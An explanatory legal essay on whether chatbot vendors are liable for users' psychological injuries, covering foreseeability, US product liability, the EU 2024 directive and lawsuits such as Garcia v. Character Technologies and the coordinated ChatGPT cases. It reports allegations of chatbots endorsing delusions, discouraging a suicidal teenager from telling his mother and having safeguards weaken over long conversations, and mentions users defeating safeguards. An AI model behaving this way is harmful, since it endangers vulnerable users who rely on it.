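Real tests are less reliable than this one. If the test missed a real danger three times in ten, the expected cost of testing first would rise to $21.4 million, still well below the cost of not testing. However, testing is pointless if no result could change the decision. If the worst outcome were ten injuries, or $30 million, the safeguard would never be worth $40 million. If the best outcome were 20 injuries, or $60 million, the vendor should add the safeguard immediately without testing.

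The probabilities in this example are guesses, and a vendor has an incentive to guess low. People may also object to weighing some users' convenience against other users' lives. Still, when a test is cheap and the worst outcome is very bad, even vendors whose guesses differ widely should decide to run the test. In that case, not knowing whether a feature will injure two people or 50 is a reason to test it.

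### Misuse, illness and the user's own choice

OpenAI's rules forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. A company that writes such a rule must expect some people to break it, and manufacturers generally have to take reasonable care over misuse they can foresee. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that the company had deliberately trained ChatGPT to keep talking to users who mention suicide while directing them to helplines. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have failed to foresee a use that it trained ChatGPT to handle.

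OpenAI has a better argument if a user worked hard to defeat the safeguards, since a careful vendor would expect users to try a simple pretext but might not expect an ingenious one. Misuse can also reduce the damages without excusing the vendor. Rane cites a case over a fatal crash in which Tesla blamed the driver, who had been relying on its Autopilot software. The jury held Tesla liable but put two-thirds of the fault on the driver.

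Evidence of earlier illness can help a vendor dispute causation but weaken its claim that the harm was unforeseeable. If Adam Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years, OpenAI can more plausibly deny that ChatGPT caused his death. But OpenAI also says that he told ChatGPT about them, which makes it harder to claim that nobody could have known he was vulnerable. The 100 or more referrals to help are evidence of care, but they also suggest that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger. According to the family's figures, reported by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. OpenAI could reply that a flag in a database does not mean an employee knew. A court would then have to decide whether a reasonable company would have had someone look at the flagged messages.

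Under the reasoning that courts apply to psychiatric hospitals, the user's own choice is a weaker defence when the safeguards were meant to prevent that choice. The vendor can still argue that its chatbot's replies made no difference.

OpenAI's statement that it could not have known the Florida gunman's plan is a good answer to Joshi's claim that it should have alerted the authorities, since nobody can report a plan they do not know about. It barely addresses the claim that ChatGPT had a dangerous design. Joshi alleges in the complaint that ChatGPT's replies were the "foreseeable result" of a system built to keep users engaged, according to News From The States. For that claim, Joshi needs to show only that it was foreseeable that some users would seek help with violence, not that OpenAI could have identified this one. OpenAI has denied any wrongdoing, PBS reported.

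In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI knew more about the user. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company flagged and banned the attacker's account in June 2025, after she repeatedly described gun violence, and that staff discussed telling the police but decided against it. The Chinese news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026) repeats this account. OpenAI's best arguments in these cases are that it had no legal duty to report her and that ChatGPT behaved responsibly. The company says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

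### Hindsight, unlimited liability and rare reactions

Vendors can fairly worry that jurors will find any harm foreseeable once it has happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in a 1995 experiment, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and said it should if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who judged in advance, 24% thought the city should take the precaution. Of those told that a flood had since happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to take it, though both groups had the same information about the risk. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

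The effect of hindsight may be even stronger in chatbot cases, because jurors will read the transcript already knowing how it ended. Rane also cites research in which people rated a harm as more foreseeable when the victim was a child or otherwise vulnerable. Hindsight matters most when jurors have to estimate how likely the harm looked beforehand or what a test would have shown, and less when the claimant can produce a warning the vendor published before the injury. A vendor can protect itself by recording its risk estimate and its reasons for choosing its tests before it releases a model.

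Another objection is that liability would have no limit if it were enough to foresee that something might go wrong. Abungu wants courts to accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably cause physical injury through "misalignment, malfunction, or misuse", which covers almost every accident that software could cause. Abungu would limit liability by having breach and proximate cause decided on a close examination of the facts. But juries usually decide those questions, so a vendor with a good defence might have to go to trial, where hindsight could count against it.

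Courts could avoid much of this problem by requiring claimants to name the kind of harm and identify something that should have made the vendor suspect it before the injury. The claim that AI can hurt people would be too general, but at least since late 2023 it would be enough to claim that a chatbot trained on users' approval may endorse a manic user's beliefs.

Vendors can also compare a user's breakdown to a rare allergy. American product law generally requires a warning about an allergy only if a substantial number of people have it, though a smaller number can be enough when the reaction is severe. Whether chatbot-related psychosis is rare depends on whether one counts the share of users affected or the number, since a tiny share of ChatGPT's users can still be a great many people.

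The comparison with cosmetics companies works poorly for users who tell the chatbot about their symptoms, because its software may process weeks of messages about neighbours spying on them, whereas a cosmetics company cannot see a customer's rash developing. It works better for people who become psychotic with no earlier sign of illness, since nobody yet knows how to recognise them in advance.

### Where the argument still works

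The argument can succeed only if the vendor had no reason to suspect this kind of harm and reasonable testing would not have revealed it. Whether this is true depends on the harm and the date.

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, no vendor could credibly claim that dangerous replies to users who say they are suicidal were unforeseeable, because DeepMind had already warned about them. The argument is stronger if the safeguards worked at first and weakened over weeks. But that argument too became very weak in August 2025, when OpenAI described the problem publicly, and it may fail earlier for a vendor whose own records show that it knew about the problem.

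Vendors could plausibly have called chatbot-related delusions unforeseeable until October 2023. From then until April 2025, they had reason to test for such delusions, so the argument depends on what a reasonable test would have found. A test like Østergaard's would probably have found the problem quickly. Since OpenAI's statements of May 2025, a vendor can hardly call it unforeseeable that a sycophantic chatbot would worsen an existing delusion. A vendor can still argue that psychosis in a previously healthy user was unforeseeable, unless a court decides that it is the same kind of harm as a worsened delusion.

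Emotional dependence has been foreseeable since at least August 2024, when OpenAI wrote about it. Vendors can still dispute whether a particular user's attachment was an injury and whether the chatbot caused it. Even before ChatGPT's release, vendors could foresee that a chatbot might encourage violence. But if they face a claim that they should have warned someone about an attack, they can still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, provided that nothing in the user's messages would have revealed the plan to a reasonable reader.

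## Can vendors be liable for harms that nobody could have foreseen?

A vendor is not negligent if it had no reason to suspect a danger and could not have found it by reasonable testing. An injured user may still have a claim under product liability, which concerns whether the product was safe rather than whether the company was careful. US courts have only begun to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Even if it is, the vendor's liability for a danger that nobody could have discovered depends on the kind of defect and where the user sues.

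### How a product liability claim works

Modern strict liability for products in California dates from a 1963 case about a power tool, *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*. The court wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of injuries from defective products, because the people who used them could not protect themselves. The claimant has to show that the defect was already present when the product left the manufacturer's control. There are three kinds of defect:

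- **Manufacturing defect:** one item differs from the design, like a bottle with a crack in it.
- **Design defect:** every item has the same fault.
- **Warning defect:** the manufacturer did not tell users about a danger.

Claims about chatbots will mostly involve design and warnings, since everyone who uses a given version gets the same model.

The California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) sets out the state's two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective unless the manufacturer proves that its dangers do not outweigh its benefits.

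The user who came to believe the neighbours were spying on them could try both tests. Ordinary people probably do not expect a chatbot to advise someone to avoid their sister because of a delusion. But they may have no clear expectation about whether it will detect a delusion that develops over a hundred practical requests. Under the risk-utility test, jurors might compare the chatbot with one that regularly checked the whole conversation for warning signs. They would weigh the injuries this could prevent against its cost and any loss of usefulness.

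Jurors need to know whether to judge the risk by what people knew when the vendor released the product or by what they know at trial. In 1973 the legal scholar John Wade proposed assuming that the manufacturer had known about the danger, and then asking whether selling the product would have been negligent. New Jersey's courts adopted this approach.

Wade's approach can reverse the result. In the earlier example of a new memory feature, the expected losses were $34.8 million and the safeguard cost $40 million. Suppose that no test could have narrowed down the risk, so the vendor was not negligent to omit the safeguard, but the feature then injured 50 people, at a cost of $150 million. Under Wade's approach, a court would treat the vendor as having known about all 50 injuries, so the feature would be defective without the safeguard.

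### How foreseeability returned to strict liability

The New Jersey Supreme Court took this reasoning to its limit in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Workers who had fallen ill and the families of some who had died sued asbestos manufacturers for failing to warn of the danger. The manufacturers replied that until the 1960s nobody could have known that asbestos insulation endangered the people who worked with it. The court assumed this was true but still refused to allow the defence, because the products had been unsafe regardless of what scientists knew at the time. Quoting the legal scholar Page Keeton, it asked why a company should pay for a danger that only a genius could have discovered but not for an equally serious one that nobody could have discovered.

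The judges also had practical reasons. They thought it fairer for manufacturers to insure against these harms and include the cost in their prices than to leave the victims to bear it. Scientific knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so making manufacturers pay for undiscovered dangers encourages them to look for such dangers. The judges also doubted that a jury could work out what scientists might have discovered decades earlier.

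The New Jersey Supreme Court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman had grey teeth because her father, a doctor, had given her a tetracycline antibiotic when she was a small child. The judges decided that manufacturers generally have to warn only about dangers that they knew of or should have known of. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," they wrote. They restricted *Beshada* to its own circumstances but did not overrule it. A federal district court in New Jersey later concluded that asbestos manufacturers still could not defend themselves by arguing that the dangers had been unknowable (*In re Asbestos Litigation*, 1986).

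Even so, *Feldman* holds manufacturers to the same expert standard as *Borel*, the earlier asbestos case, and they may have to find out how people use their products. They must also prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available.

The evidence in the case shows how early a duty to warn might arise. A 1956 article had reported that tetracycline accumulated in the growing bones and teeth of mice. In 1959 another described dark staining in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. Feldman's expert thought the manufacturer should have started investigating in 1956, while the manufacturer's expert thought only controlled studies could have settled the matter. The court asked whether the information supported a reasonable inference that the danger was likely, and did not require proof of causation. It added that complaints from a substantial number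 of doctors or consumers would be enough.

By this standard, Østergaard's 2023 editorial might not have required chatbot vendors to warn about delusions, because it offered a hypothesis without a confirmed case. ChatGPT users' complaints in April 2025 are much closer to the kind of evidence the court had in mind.

California also limits the duty to warn to risks that could have been known. Carl Anderson, an electrician, said that he had developed lung disease after working around asbestos in a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976. The California Supreme Court allowed the manufacturers to argue that nobody could have known of the risk, since otherwise they would become "the virtual insurer" of their products' safety. But if a company reasonably decides not to warn because its own tests contradict other scientists' findings, it may have a good defence to a negligence claim but not to a strict liability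 claim if the scientific community knew of the danger. A chatbot vendor facing a strict liability claim therefore could not rely on reassuring launch tests if the best available research had already established the risk.

Justice Stanley Mosk objected that this difference often means little in practice, because under either theory a manufacturer is liable only for risks it knew or could have known about. Justice Allen Broussard noted in a separate opinion that the ruling applied only to warnings, and argued that under the consumer-expectations test it may not matter whether anyone could have discovered the danger. In one example, a woman developed toxic shock syndrome after using a tampon in the ordinary way, and in 1985 an appeal court approved the trial judge's refusal to tell the jury that the manufacturer had no duty to warn of unknowable dangers.

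In California, then, a user harmed by an undiscoverable fault would have a better chance with a claim that the chatbot was less safe than people expect than with a claim that the vendor failed to warn them. The first claim might still fail, as it did before the first jury in Anderson. That jury heard no evidence about what scientists could have known and applied only the consumer-expectations test, but it found no design defect. The trial judge later ordered a new trial.

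### What the European directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must write it into their laws. Germany's parliament first debated its bill to do so in March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026).

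Software counts as a product under the directive, even if it is free. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, confirm that this includes AI systems that people use over the internet, but they exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. The possible argument that a chatbot's replies are only information looks weak, because the recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and a model generates each reply by running. No court has yet had to decide this under the new rules.

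Chatbots already on the market remain under the old rules unless the vendor substantially modifies them. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, an update is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the vendor did not foresee in its original risk assessment. The law treats a substantially modified chatbot as a new product released on the date of the update.

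A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and it cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant could not win just by showing that a rival's chatbot handled delusions more safely.

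Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the European Union has made this easier in several ways:

1. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
2. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
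3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
4. If the case is too complex for the claimant to prove the defect or the causal link, the claimant needs to show only that it is likely.

The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The fourth could matter most for psychological harm. Someone who became manic after four nights of chatting usually cannot prove that the chatbot caused the mania, rather than the mania causing the chatting. If the court accepts that proving this is excessively difficult, the person needs to show only that the defect was a likely cause. The vendor could respond with evidence that the person had stopped sleeping before the first chat.

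### The development-risk defence

The directive keeps a development-risk defence, under which a vendor is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The vendor's own knowledge is irrelevant, because the recitals refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible. This is stricter than negligence, which depends only on what a reasonable company would have found. A vendor could act reasonably, fail to suspect a danger, and still be liable because a specialist elsewhere could have detected it.

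Manufacturers normally lose control of a product when they sell it, and can defend themselves by showing that the defect arose later. Under the European Union's new rules, however, a product remains in their control for as long as they can update it. A vendor is therefore liable if its own update makes a chatbot defective, or if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the chatbot safe.

Which date counts for the development-risk defence is less clear. The article refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while it was in the manufacturer's control, so a vendor might claim that meeting the test at either time is enough. The recital on how to measure that knowledge mentions only the period of control. Suppose a vendor releases a chatbot in January 2027 with a fault nobody could detect, and in June researchers publish a way to detect it. If the recital is the better guide,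 the vendor could no longer use the defence against someone harmed in September.

Countries can also deny vendors this defence. They may keep existing laws that deny it if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also deny it for specific categories of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. A government could try to remove the defence for companion chatbots, which would make their vendors liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered.

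### Infected blood and unpredictable replies

The closest precedent for a chatbot is *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), which the English High Court decided under the law that put the 1985 directive into effect. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products. The medical profession knew that some donated blood was infected, but the blood authorities argued that they could not have detected the virus in the particular bags the claimants received.

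Mr Justice Burton decided that the development-risk defence protects producers only against unknown risks. Once a risk is known, or should be known from accessible information, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so "at his own risk", even if it cannot tell which items are dangerous. The defence can cover an occasional fault only before anyone knows about the problem.

A vendor that knows its chatbot sometimes reinforces delusions, but cannot tell in which conversations, is in a similar position to the blood authorities. By Burton's reasoning, it could not defend itself by saying that the particular reply was unpredictable. Vendors may have even less of an excuse, because the blood authorities had to supply hospitals, while no vendor has to offer the public a chatbot.

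The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could have foreseen the particular injury. In a negligence case, a vendor might argue that psychosis in a previously healthy user was unforeseeable. Under the directive, that argument would probably fail if it was already possible to discover that the chatbot's tendency to endorse false beliefs endangered people with existing delusions.

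The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether a chatbot is defective. An infected bag of blood differs from the clean blood that everyone expects. Every user of a chatbot gets the same model, so a court would have to judge the whole design, a task Burton expected to be more complicated. Burton also acknowledged that a product might not be defective if the public fully knows about a risk and accepts it. Patients had received no warning about hepatitis, whereas many people know that chatbots make mistakes. But someone who knows that a chatbot might get a date wrong doesn't necessarily know that it might make a manic episode worse.

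The ruling comes from a single trial judge interpreting the old directive, so courts in EU countries do not have to follow it. The table compares how different rules would treat a danger that nobody could have discovered.

| Type of claim | Would the vendor be liable? | Who has to prove what people could have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No | The user |
| Failure to warn, New Jersey (*Feldman*) | No | The vendor |
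| Failure to warn, California (*Anderson*) | No | The user |
| Design defect, California (consumer expectations) | Possibly, on Justice Broussard's view | Nobody, on the same view |
| New EU directive | No, unless the country has removed the defence | The vendor |

### When the only injury is psychological

American product liability developed mainly around physical injuries. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier edition of the summary of American law, makes sellers of defective products liable for "physical harm" to users or their property (quoted in *Feldman*). People who are physically injured can usually claim for the distress that comes with the injury. If distress is the only injury, many states allow a negligence claim only in limited circumstances, such as when the defendant put the claimant in physical danger or the distress produced physical symptoms. Courts have worried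 that distress is common, hard to measure and easy to fake.

California law is sometimes more generous to claimants and can allow a claim for serious emotional distress without physical injury, for instance if the defendant had taken on a duty concerning the claimant's emotional state. A user might argue that a vendor took on such a duty by advertising a companion chatbot as a source of emotional support. That argument would be harder to make about a general assistant.

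The European Union's directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The recitals describe this as damage, certified by a doctor, that affects the person's general health and could require treatment.

Three hypothetical users show how the type of harm affects a claim. The first survives a suicide attempt with lasting injuries, which American law and the directive would both treat as physical. The second spends three months in a psychotic episode and loses their job but is physically unhurt. In the United States, they might have to rely on physical symptoms, such as weeks without sleep, while in the EU a diagnosis should be enough to establish the damage. The third becomes very attached to a companion chatbot and sees less of their friends. They would probably have no claim under the directive unless a doctor diagnosed a recognised disorder, and would struggle in most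 American states too. Emotional dependence is therefore the harm least likely to lead to compensation, even though it has the best causal evidence.

### Should liability be stricter?

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that AI developers should face strict liability because they create risks for other people without bearing the cost. Negligence law would require only that they adopt well-established precautions. Strict liability would also give them a reason to discover new ones, because they would have to pay for all the harm they caused. This extends the argument about safety research in *Beshada*, and it seems strongest for failures nobody yet understands well.

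In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Strict liability covers such dangerous activities only if they are also uncommon. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so the comparison fits consumer chatbots poorly.

Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophes too large for any company or insurer to pay for. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If the system also had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that these proposals are controversial. They are also largely unnecessary for psychological injuries to chatbot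 users, because a large vendor could normally afford to compensate each person.

Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance is more relevant. It would spread the losses and give insurers a reason to demand evidence of safety before a release. If a chatbot with 900 million users caused 1,000 serious injuries a year, each costing $3 million, the total of $3 billion would come to about $3.33 per user, which is far easier to bear than one family's loss of $3 million.

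Insurers, however, set prices using past claims, and there are no past claims for an undiscovered danger. The asbestos manufacturers made a similar point in *Beshada*, and the court answered that prices could include the cost of insuring against the possibility that a product turns out defective. Insurance works best when losses are independent, as most car accidents are. A faulty chatbot update can reach every user within days, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, so thousands of claims could arise at once. Insurers might respond by capping or refusing cover.

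The other main objection is that strict liability could discourage useful products. The California Supreme Court gave this reason for not making drug companies pay for unknowable side effects. Weil replies that strict liability deters an activity only if the activity's risks exceed its benefits, and that governments can subsidise activities that benefit the wider public.

This reply is less convincing for conversations with distressed users. Suppose these conversations prevent 30 serious injuries a year and cause 10. A vendor that had to pay for all 10, and earned nothing from the 30, might refuse to discuss distress at all, leaving 20 more people injured each year. A subsidy for preventing injuries would be hard to calculate, since nobody can count the injuries prevented. Holding vendors liable only for defective chatbots reduces this problem, because under the risk-utility test the vendor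 could rely on the 30 injuries prevented. It would still be liable if a feasible design change would have prevented some of the 10 without losing those benefits. The case for strict liability for defective chatbots is therefore stronger than the case for making vendors pay for every injury their chatbots cause.

Removing the defence for undiscoverable defects might help fewer users than it seems. Vendors and researchers had publicly described most of the known failures by late 2025, so the defence would rarely succeed for later injuries of the same kind. Many claimants will find it harder to prove that the chatbot caused their illness than to defeat this defence, and the EU's presumptions would help them more with that proof than removing the defence would.

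## What have courts decided so far?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have heard the evidence and found a chatbot vendor liable for a user's psychological injury. Judges have ruled mainly on preliminary questions, such as whether a claim can go ahead. To decide that, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy, so a claimant who wins such a ruling has not yet proved those allegations.

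| Case | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A 14-year-old's suicide | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026 |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | 33 suits by users and bereaved families, including the Raines | One San Francisco judge is managing them, with no known ruling on whether the claims are legally sufficient |
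| The Soelberg estate's federal suit | A man who killed his mother and himself | Going ahead alongside a state suit over the mother's death |
| The Florida State University suit | A mass shooting | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it |
| State attorney general suits | Alleged harm to children and false claims about safety | Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states in October |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

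The most detailed ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for 12-year-olds. According to the complaint, he talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Sewell fatally injured himself moments after exchanging messages with the character, and died an hour later.

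Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on the LaMDA model. The defendants argued that product liability did not apply because the app was a service. Judge Anne Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. Courts had rejected product claims over a violent video game and over *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit alleging that the app's design had distracted a Lyft driver, who then hit the plaintiff.

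Conway applied the same distinction. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims that arose from defects in the app, but not for those that arose from ideas expressed in it, including the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks or any way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms.

The line between design and ideas is hard to draw for a chatbot, because most of its design appears as text. Conway counted mannerisms such as stuttering and "Uhm" as design, although they are also text. By the same reasoning, sycophancy could count as design, since it results from training and affects replies on every subject. A complaint about one dangerous sentence would be closer to a complaint about ideas. Conway tied the harmful conversations to design by reasoning that they were "only possible because of the alleged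 design defects". That is generous to claimants, because a chatbot's design makes all its replies possible.

Conway also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care. Conway relied on a general rule of Florida law, under which a duty arises when someone creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and is in a position to control it. Garcia made many allegations that the defendants knew of such a risk. For example, she alleged that Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a model's words. Conway did not base the duty on control over Sewell himself. Garcia accepted that the company never had physical custody of him, and cited no authority for treating control over an app as control over its user.

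The ruling describes the risk broadly, so Garcia did not have to allege that anyone could foresee a teenager's attachment to a fictional queen. But it leaves the harder question of breach for later, as *Cabral* does in California.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway allowed the claim that Google had supplied a component, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google helped to integrate it. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge, so it is not enough that Google should have known. Conway found Garcia's allegations about internal research on LaMDA's dangers sufficient at this stage. If other judges agree, a company that supplies a model could face claims over another company's chatbot.

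Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. In July 2025 she refused permission for an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Because the parties then settled, no jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law blogger Eric Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more lawsuits but warned that early wins like this one might give claimants "false hope".

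### The coordinated cases in California

The Raines' lawsuit is now part of a much larger proceeding. Their complaint alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, that it became his closest confidant, and that it discouraged him from telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and no court has decided which account is right.

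In February 2026, the Superior Court of California coordinated twelve lawsuits from four counties, including the Raines', in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026, JCCP 5431). Coordinated cases remain separate, but one judge manages them and can decide the legal questions they share. Some claimants had asked for coordination, and OpenAI supported it. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. The order halted all challenges to the complaints until a new judge took charge, which delayed the Raines' case even though they had sued months before most of the others.

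The lawyers who requested coordination argued that the cases concern the same version of ChatGPT. They blamed its memory, human mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability for making users psychologically dependent. They acknowledged that appeal courts have decided very little about such claims.

By December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Schulman does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether the claims are legally sufficient. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". A second article in the National Law Review suggests that this description would be decisive if the court accepted it, since it could end the strict liability claims. But most of the lawsuits also allege negligence, which applies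 to services as well as products.

Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents claimants, announced three more lawsuits in San Francisco in October. In one, Charbel Habib is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in Lebanon in April 2026. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was going to suffer. According to Focal News, the lawsuit alleges that when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

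Adam Raine died four months before OpenAI publicly described how its safeguards weaken in long conversations, while Mathias Habib died almost eight months afterward. If weakened safeguards contributed to both deaths, OpenAI would find it much harder to call the second death unforeseeable.

### When someone else is hurt

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. First County Bank sued on behalf of Adams's estate in California state court. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued separately in federal court. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his paranoid belief that his family was spying on him, and that OpenAI knew of the risks to mentally ill users.

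OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because of the similar one in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Seeborg accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law on parallel cases. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

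Seeborg's reasons do bear on foreseeability, however. He wrote that a failure-to-warn claim depends on whether the vendor knew or should have known of the risk, and that the risk of Soelberg harming himself might differ from the risk of his harming his mother. He also treated the cause of each death as a separate question. One set of conversations could therefore lead to liability for one death but not the other. The published evidence suggests that a vendor might have had plenty of warning about suicidal users but much less about deluded users who become violent.

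The Florida State University case raises similar questions, but the victim had no connection with the user. OpenAI moved to dismiss Vandana Joshi's lawsuit, arguing in part that it had no duty to warn anyone, and the court had apparently not ruled on the motion as of early December.

The *Garcia* ruling could help Joshi, because Florida's general rule concerns risks to "others" and does not require a special relationship. It is less clear that OpenAI could control the risk once the gunman had closed the app. OpenAI can also point to cases such as *James v. Meow Media* (2002), which Conway cited. In that case, a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in games, films and internet material as products after they had allegedly led someone to kill.

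### What the social media cases add

Courts considered similar questions about social media for several years before the chatbot cases. In March 2023, a California judge found in *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* that Facebook was more like a service than a product, and dismissed a claim over its design. That November, the federal judge handling hundreds of lawsuits over teenagers' social media use considered whether each challenged feature resembled a physical product, rather than classifying whole platforms. Conway cited both decisions and reached a result closer to the second.

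In October 2023, the Los Angeles judge overseeing the state-court cases over social media addiction rejected the product liability claims but let negligence claims go ahead. If Schulman took the same approach to ChatGPT, the families could still go to trial, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Whether ChatGPT is a product matters most for the harms that were hardest to foresee, because the families could not use California's consumer-expectations test if it isn't one. Under that test, it may not matter whether anyone could have discovered the danger.

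In 2026 some of these cases reached juries. *Built to Blame*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says that a jury has applied "product liability logic" to algorithmic design. According to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*, a federal judge in the states' case against Meta mostly declined to rule for either side without a trial. The judge planned to use an advisory jury, whose verdict would not bind the court. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta settled that August, agreeing to an $18 billion deal and stronger child-safety measures.

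These outcomes show that claims about addictive design can survive long enough to become very expensive. They do not establish that a chatbot is defective, and a settlement sets no precedent. Chatbots also differ from social media in a way that affects both main defences. A social media company mostly distributes what other people write, so a judge can separate its design, such as endless scrolling, from the posts. A chatbot vendor's own software writes the replies, which makes it harder for the vendor to blame third parties but also harder for a claimant to separate design from speech.

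### Are a chatbot's replies protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to limit speech, and courts can apply it to lawsuits for damages as well as to statutes. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights, as a beer seller in an earlier case could rely on the rights of its young male customers. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech.

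The defendants compared the characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue. Conway replied that the defendants had not explained how their characters were like those in games. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had suggested in a 2024 case that a company makes an expressive choice when it writes an algorithm to exclude a particular view, but perhaps not when it leaves the decision to an AI model. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, so the company could raise the defence again later.

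AEI, a conservative think tank, has argued that chatbot output is speech and that Conway's approach would discourage the development of generative AI. The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory" and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The critics have a good point about listeners, because someone who asks a chatbot to explain Stoicism receives ideas regardless of who or what wrote the sentences. Conway herself quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the Amendment refers to speech rather than speakers. A law that banned chatbots from discussing Stoicism would surely raise First Amendment concerns.

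But the First Amendment would not necessarily bar every claim. A requirement to check users' ages or provide a way to report problems does not target any idea. Sycophancy is a harder case, because a court that penalises a vendor when its chatbot agrees with a delusion is objecting to what the chatbot wrote. The claimant could answer that the design fault is a tendency to agree with users whatever they believe.

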